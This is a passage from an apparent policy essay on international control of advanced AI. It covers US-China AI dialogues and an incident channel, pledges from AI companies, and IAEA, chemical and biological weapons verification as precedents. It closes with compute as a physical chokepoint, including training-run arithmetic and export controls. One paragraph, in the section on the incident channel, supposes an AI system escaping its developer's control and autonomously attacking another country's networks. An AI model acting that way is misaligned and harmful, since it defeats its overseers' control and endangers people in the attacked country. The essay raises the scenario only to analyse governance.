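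The United Nations General Assembly created two further bodies in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report on AI's risks, opportunities and effects. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and other groups scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with non-military AI. The panel is not allowed to tell states what to do, and the dialogue produces a summary by its chairs rather than binding decisions.

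The United States opposed even this panel. The General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, had told the Security Council the previous September that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

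China officially takes the opposite position. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which would probably have its headquarters in the city. Chinese officials have presented it mainly as a way to share the technology with poorer countries and coordinate standards, and have not proposed that it cap training runs. At the same conference a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly from the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). American officials can reasonably suspect that such a body would spread Chinese influence as well as safety standards.

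Kratsios objects to central control, but a limit on AGI does not require it. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other directly, without a world authority above them. The administration voted against a panel of scientists, but it could in principle still make a deal with Beijing, and in 2026 it began to explore one.

### Three summits between Washington and Beijing

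The United States and China held one round of official talks on AI under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. Two years later, Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to launch a new intergovernmental dialogue, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first such dialogue under the Trump administration.

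Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, shortly before Xi's state visit, and proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. The negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). This made agreement easier because the two sides did not have to settle their largest dispute over AI first. It also meant that the United States could not offer looser chip controls in exchange for Chinese restraint.

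At the Washington summit, which ended on 25 September, the U.S. and Chinese governments established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in an otherwise almost identical sentence. Both texts appear in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

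The American name for the dialogue is misleading. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", so his administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, and the dialogue is not specifically about superintelligence in the usual sense. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's statement that both sides had agreed to use the new term. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, still used the old one. The difference is minor, but both governments would have to agree on what "superintelligence" means before a treaty could cap it.

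Neither result restricts what anyone may build. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reports that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said there were "no specific new AI developments" from the meeting, and that Trump did not intend to change American regulation of advanced AI. Xi called for AI to remain under human control. *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports a more positive account from his foreign minister, Wang Yi, who said the leaders had agreed to make good use of the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

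Commentators compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. A hotline helps when both sides want to avoid an accident or a misunderstanding, as they might if an AI system escaped its developer's control. If a Chinese model began attacking American networks by itself, for example, a quick warning from Beijing could stop Washington from treating it as a deliberate attack. But the channel gives little help in detecting a breakout, because each government decides what to report, and a state that was secretly racing ahead would be very unlikely to report it.

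Much about the channel was still undecided months later. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. At the Washington summit, the two sides made a similar promise on military matters, agreeing to sign a memorandum on crisis communications. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, who thought the emphasis on working-level contacts could make the relationship more durable than friendship between two leaders would.

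Bessent hoped the next round would go further. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods would help a later treaty, because the parties would need an agreed way to recognise a dangerous model. The methods could also help both governments estimate the risk better, and neither government would have to reveal its most capable system to get these benefits.

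Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that they had discussed "SI" and agreed on the need for at least "minimum guardrails", but had not defined the term. He said the same day that he opposed strong regulation of the technology and would not allow it. That week the United States tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips.

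Bessent described a more specific commitment to CNBC. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview he said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead over China. He saw no conflict between the two positions, and there is none, because the pledge concerns who gives the order to attack and does not limit how capable either state's AI can be.

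The Shenzhen pledge has a precedent in Lima in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. By Bessent's account, the new commitment is much wider, covering every major military operation, but it is also vaguer. An officer who spends an hour weighing a strike and one who takes two seconds to approve a machine's plan could both count as "involved". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the promise would work. A rival could hardly check it without seeing inside command systems, which are among states' most closely guarded secrets.

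China's official account is much less detailed than either American one. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks, and should ensure that AI always remains under human control. The article mentions neither guardrails nor a military pledge. Beijing may have chosen to emphasise other subjects. Still, an agreement that only one party has described in public is a weak commitment, because the other party could later deny its details without contradicting itself.

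It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November round. EconoTimes still described it as pending two days before the summit, and neither Xinhua's report from Shenzhen nor Bessent's later account mentions a session or a decision from one. The leaders' conversation about AI may have taken its place. A separate meeting that day between Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin produced a joint declaration that covered dialogue on nuclear risks but no new agreement on advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

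The two governments went from having no official AI talks to an incident channel and a statement about military use in about six months, during a trade dispute, which gives some reason for optimism. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed on a hotline in June 1963, before signing a partial nuclear test ban that August. But the test ban built on years of earlier negotiation, and each side could detect most forbidden tests from outside the other's territory. The AI talks don't yet have a similar history of negotiation or a similar way to detect violations.

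### What the companies have offered

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. On paper, the agreement goes further than any of the laws above because it includes a promise to stop. However, each company sets its own levels, judges its own models against them, and faces no penalty under the agreement for going back on its promises.

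In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government, in an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does a growing share of AI research. They asked for the ability to slow down, which is a smaller request than an immediate slowdown and easier for a worried government to grant. Building the tools would also help answer S3.

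Amodei's call for slower development followed in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed it. Support from the heads of competing laboratories is some evidence that they see the race as a trap, as the trust dilemma predicts. The evidence is not strong, because a company gives up very little by calling for a slowdown that depends on everybody else.

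In November Amodei proposed legislation in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier laboratories would have to assess their risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block a training run it considered too risky. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

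This plan would go well beyond SB 53, which relies on companies to publish information and gives nobody the power to stop a training run. The waiting period targets the point when each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, which is when a race could accelerate most. It also gives a rough idea of how much R2 matters. If only American companies had to wait, a foreign rival could gain two or three months on them with every generation, which could quickly erase a small lead. If both sides waited equally long, their relative positions would stay roughly the same. A domestic law can't make foreign rivals wait, but evaluators who had worked inside American laboratories would be useful if a treaty later required inspections.

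David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors, according to a December 2026 Axios report, *AI leaders beg*. The suspicion is reasonable, because large laboratories can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than small ones. It is less persuasive against rules that apply only to the largest training runs, which small companies cannot afford anyway. The danger could also still be real even if a company benefits from the rule.

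Companies that tried to slow down together without a law would face an antitrust problem. American law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, and a joint delay to new models could look much like such an agreement. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, arguing that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that the companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

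The subscribers have a difficult case if their only evidence is public statements. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that such a claim must include facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just parallel behaviour by competitors. The law also allows companies to lobby together for legislation, even if it would reduce competition. This protects most of what the laboratories' leaders did in September, but would not protect a private deal to delay their models. The risk of being sued may therefore discourage such a deal, which is the cooperation that would matter most.

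Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution makes sense, because companies could use a broad exemption for "safety" to hide agreements on prices or customers. Guidance could establish which technical discussions regulators would allow, though private plaintiffs could still sue. A law that ordered every laboratory to wait would largely avoid the problem, since the companies would be obeying the government rather than making agreements with each other. Antitrust law is therefore an obstacle to voluntary restraint but hardly to a treaty, which each state would put into effect through its own law.

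No government has yet accepted a cap on its most capable AI or let a rival's inspectors into a data centre. Critics can fairly cite this in support of R3. But the public accounts of the three summits mention no offer of a mutual cap from either side, so they show that Washington and Beijing have not tried to exchange limits, not that either refused.

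## How nuclear, chemical and biological agreements use physical limits

The United States and China already admit international inspectors to chemical plants and some civilian nuclear sites. According to premise S1, such inspections work because the weapons require scarce materials and large plants. This describes nuclear weapons fairly well, but chemical and biological weapons poorly.

### Accounting for nuclear material

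A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Uranium ore is fairly common, but only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Weapons programmes usually raise that share to around 90% in an enrichment plant. Plutonium barely exists in nature, so a reactor has to produce it and another plant has to separate it from the spent fuel. The processed material is therefore scarce because the plants are hard to build. Advanced AI chips are scarce for much the same reason, since the factories that make them are also hard to build.

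The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-affiliated body in Vienna. Each state declares its nuclear material and the design of the plants that hold it. Plant operators keep accounts, which inspectors compare with their own measurements. For each part of a plant, they calculate

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

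If a plant starts with 500 kg, receives 100 kg, ships 80 kg and ends with 519 kg, 1 kg is missing. The cause may be a measurement error, residue in the pipes, or diversion to a weapons programme. Seals and cameras help inspectors tell whether anyone has moved material between visits.

Inspectors also need to know how much missing material would matter. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (enriched to at least 20%). For uranium below that level, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, about as much as 10 tonnes of natural uranium contains. The figures are higher than the minimum needed for a bomb because they allow for losses in manufacturing.

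The time allowed for detection depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into weapon parts, assuming it has already built and tested everything else. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks for their pure compounds, one to three months for spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors therefore visit a plutonium store more often than a store of fresh reactor fuel.

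Money and politics also affect these figures. Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA, which is already short of money, did the same, it would need to inspect about twice as often. At plants that process tonnes of plutonium a year, measurement error alone can exceed a significant quantity. States have accepted a system that makes cheating risky but does not guarantee that inspectors will catch it.

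A limit on training runs could use the same reasoning. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about a month on 100,000 H100s, so if a treaty banned runs of that size, inspectors who came every three months could miss a whole run unless instruments kept records between visits. The comparison is imperfect because better algorithms keep increasing what a developer can do with 10²⁶ FLOP, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb changes little over time.

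### Iraq, Iran and undeclared sites

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha nuclear centre twice a year. Thorne (1992), who took part in the later inspections, reports in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that the areas Iraq had declared made up little more than a quarter of the site. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the inspectors much wider powers. They learned that Iraq had nearly 400 tonnes of unreported natural uranium, had worked on several methods of enrichment, and had a large, well-funded programme to design a weapon.

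The size of the programme helped expose it. At a site called Tarmiya, inspectors noticed far more electrical equipment than the declared transformer factory would need. Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the first team had left. The discs were magnets for an enrichment method that the United States had abandoned decades earlier. When guards kept the next team out of a military camp, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back gate. Their colleagues caught up with nearly a hundred vehicles carrying the equipment.

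None of this evidence had helped while inspectors could visit only declared areas. Iraq also shows the danger of watching for only one technical method. AI rules would carry the same risk if they assumed that everyone would keep training models in the same way. But Iraq had just lost a war and was under sanctions, and a great power would not accept inspections on those terms.

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary agreement. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Additional Protocol Adopted* explains that it expands the information and access participating states must provide. These states report on everything from uranium mines to the manufacture of centrifuges. Inspectors can visit places the state has not declared as nuclear sites, often with 24 hours' notice, and take samples to check for traces of nuclear material.

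In 2024, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements with the IAEA, and 137 of these also had the Additional Protocol. The agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in only 75 of the 137. For another 61, it reached that conclusion only for declared material. Even with scarce material and decades of practice, inspectors find it much harder to show that nothing is hidden than to check what a state has reported.

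Iran is a more recent failure. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and barred inspectors from most of its nuclear sites after Israel and the United States bombed several of them in June 2025. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% when the attacks began. That is up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. A year later, the agency could not say where the uranium was or how much remained, even though it estimates that a state could turn such material into weapon parts within weeks. In November 2026, Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the agency still did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran had declared the day before the bombing started.

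Sceptics can fairly conclude that scarce material is of little help once a state shuts inspectors out. But earlier inspections had verified almost all of the uranium enriched to 60%, so other governments at least know roughly how much is missing. If an AI treaty collapsed, governments would have a similar record of chips, but the chips could already be running a forbidden training programme.

### Chemical weapons and ordinary factories

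The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 parties. It divides the most relevant chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 includes nerve and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses, while industry often makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025). Phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War, is on Schedule 3 because manufacturers use it to make plastics. The convention also bans the use of any other toxic chemical as a weapon, so whether a chemical is legal often depends on its purpose.

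Governments declare their relevant plants every year to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its inspectors can visit plants whose annual output exceeds a threshold. According to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, this is between 10 kg and 10 tonnes for Schedule 2 chemicals, and 200 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals and many unscheduled ones. Inspectors check that the plant matches its declaration and look for signs of banned production. The OPCW inspected 200 industrial sites in 2024, including 137 in the category for unscheduled chemicals (OPCW, 2025). UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, reports that the OPCW also carried out its 500th industry inspection in China that year.

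S1 is largely wrong about chemistry because most of the inputs are ordinary industrial goods, and many of the plants are ordinary too. States declared 97 former weapons plants, converted 23 to peaceful uses and destroyed the rest. The Chemical Weapons Convention relies on declarations, output thresholds and visits to factories, most of which are operating legally. Under this system, eight states gave up all the chemical weapons they had declared, including about 70,500 tonnes in the most serious category. The United States finished last, in July 2023.

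Some states also had undeclared weapons. Inspectors verified the destruction of 42 chemical bombs in Syria in August 2026, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that the former government had never declared them.

For such cases, the convention allows challenge inspections. A party that suspects another of a violation can ask the OPCW to send inspectors to any site on the other's territory. The suspected state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country. It can protect unrelated secrets but cannot refuse the inspection, which only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's executive council can stop. No state had requested one by the end of 2024, although the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations. A government that requests an inspection may have to reveal its intelligence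 sources, faces embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and risks a similar request in return. Governments may therefore hesitate to request one even when they suspect cheating, so an AI treaty should not depend on challenge inspections alone but also use routine visits, which don't require an accusation.

The chemical precedent is also limited because chemical weapons are of modest use against well-equipped armies. States gave up little by banning them, and a few hidden tonnes would not let one state dominate the rest. The treaty can therefore work despite some undetected cheating, but a cap on superintelligence might fail after a single violation.

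### A biological weapons treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspection system. A party that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and began to violate it almost immediately. Around 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes, and the whole weapons programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments suspected violations but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

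This case is the strongest precedent for people who, like Dodge and Hochberg, expect a rival to sign an AI treaty and cheat. A great power hid a huge programme for well over a decade, which shows that size alone does not expose a violation when the buildings have a plausible civilian purpose. However, no other state had the right to inspect those buildings, so the case shows the danger of a treaty without verification and is weaker evidence about treaties that have it.

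Negotiators later tried to add inspections. In 2001 the United States rejected their draft, arguing that it would not catch violators and would expose secrets in biodefence and the drug industry. This is the conflict between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. The conflict is worse in biology because dangerous organisms occur in nature and grow in the same equipment that companies use to make vaccines. They also multiply by themselves, so an inspector would learn little from counting vials.

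### Norms for cyber tools

Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, an article for Perry World House, argues that AGI belongs with information technologies such as cyber tools, which exert no direct physical force. Arms control has relied on tests, quantities or uses that others could see, and states have given "non-kinetic" technologies informal rules at best. Aircraft, chemical weapons and nuclear fission all became the subject of treaties, but automation did not, despite decades of military use.

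The record on cyber tools supports this. In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including Americans, Chinese and Russians, agreed on voluntary norms, one of which was that states should not knowingly damage one another's critical infrastructure. The General Assembly endorsed their report that December, the same month that Russian military hackers cut off power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine.

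Dumbacher's rule has exceptions. Radio is on the non-kinetic list, yet the International Telecommunication Union's radio regulations are a binding treaty. They work partly because countries that ignore them suffer interference themselves. Autonomous weapons are on the kinetic list but are covered only by a non-binding declaration. Whether something exerts force may matter less than whether states can count it and whether they gain from a shared rule. Cyber tools are hard to count because hackers can write them on ordinary computers, and governments have little to gain from a shared rule because they use these tools for spying every day. Finished AI models pose similar problems, but frontier training depends on chips. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues consider chips easier to control than data or algorithms because chips are physical objects.

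### Chips and weights compared with older technologies

| | Scarcity | Visibility | Civilian use | Copying | What inspectors can count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | High; requires enrichment | Plants are often detectable, small stores are not | Mostly reactor fuel, at low enrichment | None | Kilograms and centrifuges |
| Listed chemicals | Low for many industrial ones | Plants look like other chemical plants | Very little for Schedule 1, large for Schedule 3 | None | Tonnes made, used and traded |
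| Pathogens | Low; many occur in nature | Low; laboratories look alike | Medicine and vaccines | They multiply by themselves | Laboratories and equipment |
| AI chips | High for advanced chips | High for large clusters, low for small ones | Very large | None | Chips and their power use |
| Model weights | None once someone has the file | Almost none | Very large | Perfect and almost free | Very little beyond registered copies |

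Chips are scarce and hard to make, like enriched uranium, but their civilian uses are more like those of industrial chemicals. Model weights are most like pathogens. A treaty that limits new training could borrow from nuclear accounting and chemical inspections, but neither would help much once a dangerous model has spread.

Inspectors would also learn less from counting chips than from counting uranium, because the same chip can run a weather forecast one week and a banned training run the next. Chemical inspectors have a similar problem with chemicals that have both legal and banned uses, but they can see more in a factory than chip inspectors could see in a data center.

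### Technologies that states gave up

States have also abandoned weapons that they had the materials to make, which suggests that scarcity is not the only thing that restrains them. South Africa had enriched uranium and built seven nuclear devices, but it secretly dismantled them by 1991 and admitted to them in 1993, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2023). Its reasons probably included the end of the Cold War in southern Africa and the government's reluctance to hand the weapons to a majority-rule successor.

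The American biological programme is an even clearer case, because its weapons were cheap. President Nixon ended it in 1969, before there was a treaty. Advisers argued that the United States already had nuclear weapons, and that perfecting a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mainly help poorer enemies. Both reasons were self-interested and had nothing to do with scarcity. Governments could likewise decide not to build superintelligence if they concluded that it endangered them more than it helped them. But the Soviet Union did not follow the American example, so the case does not support one country holding back alone.

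Governments have started or considered more than 30 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. This is encouraging, but many of the states that stopped had an ally's nuclear protection or gave in to American pressure. Nobody could offer the United States or China a comparable substitute for AGI, or easily force either of them to stop.

Other well-known cases are weaker evidence because they show little about whether a state would give up a technology that worked and promised a large advantage. The United States dropped nuclear-powered aircraft because they were expensive and dangerous, and missiles could do the job. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a ten-gigaton bomb, hundreds of thousands of times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it had hardly any military use. In the early 1990s, the US military's research agency ended a ten-year programme to build thinking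 machines, but the programme had fallen far short of its goals, and AI research continued elsewhere.

It is also hard to know how common restraint is. Historians may miss many examples because weapons that nobody built attract less attention. But some apparent examples are false. Until the late 1980s, an outside observer might have thought the Soviet Union had given up biological weapons, when it was secretly developing them.

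A nuclear weapons programme costs money for years before it produces anything useful, which gives a government many chances to cancel it. AI differs from this and nearly all the other cases because companies can sell each new model while they work on the next. A government that stopped AI development would therefore give up income as well as a future weapon.

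## Chips, factories and power: the physical inputs of AI and the controls on them

Anyone who has a finished model's file can copy it (premise S2), but training a model requires physical inputs that are much harder to obtain. One Dutch company makes the equipment that prints the most advanced chips, one Taiwanese company prints most of them, and a large training run draws as much power as a town. Many researchers therefore think AI has a physical bottleneck. The United States has acted on the same view since 2022 by restricting who can buy the chips.

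### The supply chain in 2026

An AI chip starts as part of a silicon wafer. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns, which fit more transistors into the same area, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes lithography machines that use it. These machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Export controls keep them out of China, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, does not expect China to produce its own until after 2030.

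TSMC, in Taiwan, uses ASML's machines to make the large majority of the world's most advanced AI chips, including those that the American company Nvidia designs. Its process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre. The best process China's SMIC has in mass production fits 113 million. SMIC could fit more with its older machines by printing each layer in several passes, but this is slow and expensive. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep its twofold lead until 2030.

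Arithmetic circuits sit idle when data reaches them too slowly, so the leading AI chips carry stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. The main suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. HBM is China's tightest bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. The Chinese memory maker CXMT is expanding, and the ratio may fall to 11 by 2028. But if Huawei used only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

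Packaging joins the logic and memory on a base with thousands of tiny wires. Huawei hopes packaging will make up for its weaker transistors. In its roadmap, Huawei promises four times the performance per chip by 2028, but SMIC's next process will increase transistor density by only about 20%, so most of the gain has to come from larger pieces of silicon or more of them in each package. Large packages are harder to make because one bad part can ruin the whole package. TSMC is also making its packages larger.

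Analysts compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of an H100. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei 880,000, less than 4% as many. The measure ignores memory and software. Huawei's software is less mature, so its chips are probably further behind in practice than by this measure.

Most of the largest data centres are American. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), citing Epoch AI's data, reports that more than 60 very large sites were operating or under construction in July 2026, and that China had three of the top 60. The data may overstate the imbalance, because Epoch AI relies on satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and the last two are easier to get in the United States.

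Electricity is the one input where China leads. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, suggest that building power plants on a vast scale could help China narrow the gap. So far, power has not made up for its shortage of chips. Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres, but in November 2026 Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated that it had roughly 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, the largest American site.

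### Detectable, excludable and quantifiable

Besides compute, a developer needs data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues, five of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern because it has three properties:

- Compute is detectable. Large-scale training takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power, and outsiders can find such a place.
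- Compute is excludable. Chips are physical objects, so whoever holds them can stop others from using them, and a chip that is busy with one job is not available for another.
- Compute is quantifiable. Anyone with access can count the chips and look up their speed, so a rule can set its limit as a number.

They add that the small number of companies in the supply chain strengthens all three properties. A government with influence over those companies can trace or withhold chips near the source.

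Compute differs from software most in that access to it is easier to restrict. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. In the 1990s it capped the strength of encryption in exported software. Companies did not want to maintain two versions, so the weaker one became the worldwide standard and made Americans less secure too, according to Freethink's *Governing AGI*. Controls on machines have worked better. For example, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC still lacks extreme ultraviolet lithography.

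The largest sites are easy to detect. At Horinger, satellite images show that builders demolished villages to make room for data centres. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, at 86 sites. Epoch AI is a private group working from satellite images, permits and news reports, and an intelligence agency can presumably do better. But smaller sites are harder to find.

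Compute is much easier to quantify from inside a building than from outside. When Epoch AI does not know which chips a site holds, it can estimate the power they need from the cooling equipment visible on the roof or beside the building. It expects about 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Estimates of national totals are rougher. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives the United States nine times China's AI compute, while the writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at roughly seven times. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses the hope that the US government has a credible secret estimate. Figures like these clearly show which country is ahead, but they could not show whether a state had exceeded a cap by 10%, so a treaty would also need declarations and inspections.

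### One training run in chips and megawatts

California's SB 53 applies above 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a developer wants to complete a run of that size in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. If each H100 manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as before, the developer needs

10²⁶ ÷ (7.8 × 10⁶ × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 32,000 chips.

A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kW, or about 1.3 kW per chip, and networking and storage raise the figure to perhaps 1.4 kW per chip. The run therefore needs about 45 MW, before cooling. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the campus, with computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s, cost $6.4 billion. At that rate, the equipment and buildings for the run would cost about $2.5 billion, so it could not be done in a garage of the kind McGinnis describes.

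| Site | H100-equivalents | Power for computing | Power per H100-equivalent | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 32,000 | 45 MW | 1.4 kW | 90 days |
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 170 MW | 2.1 kW | 36 days |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,475,000 | 946 MW | 0.64 kW | 2 days |

The last column assumes that every H100-equivalent does as much useful work as an H100 in the example, which probably makes Horinger look better than it is. The chip count for the American site comes from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, updated in late November. Using this count lowers Horinger's share from 7% to between 5% and 6%.

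The largest AI data center by power capacity is the one Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists it at 1,037 MW, which is 23 times the example and more than the city of San Diego uses on average. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues described AI supercomputers that used "up to dozens of megawatts".

The largest known training runs are also bigger than the example, though by less. *Power & grid demand*, a data page that reposts Epoch AI's estimates, lists xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁶. GPT-5 is listed at only 6 × 10²⁵, so a newer model does not always take a larger run. Developers seldom publish these numbers, so the list may omit larger runs. If Colossus 2 spent 90 days on a single run, it could reach about 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nine times Grok 4's total. Several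 companies share the site, so none is likely to have all of it for that long.

A run at the limit of what is possible in 2026 would therefore be very hard to hide, but one of 10²⁶ FLOP would be less conspicuous. Liang's article puts the combined capacity of the large sites at about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's AI compute, which implies a world total of about 44 million. The 10²⁶ FLOP example uses less than a thousandth of that total. It also draws only 45 MW, and Epoch AI usually starts to track a site at roughly 100 MW.

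Better chips will make such a run even harder to notice. The example would need only about 21 MW with chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, but about 67 MW with chips like Horinger's, so China's dependence on inefficient chips makes its large runs easier to notice. Governments could watch for runs near the frontier mostly from outside, but a treaty that set its cap far below the frontier would require much more access to ordinary data centres.

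### American export controls since 2022

In October 2022 the Biden administration banned exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and some of the tools for making them. Early the next year it persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their own chipmaking equipment. It tightened the chip rules in October 2023 and extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024.

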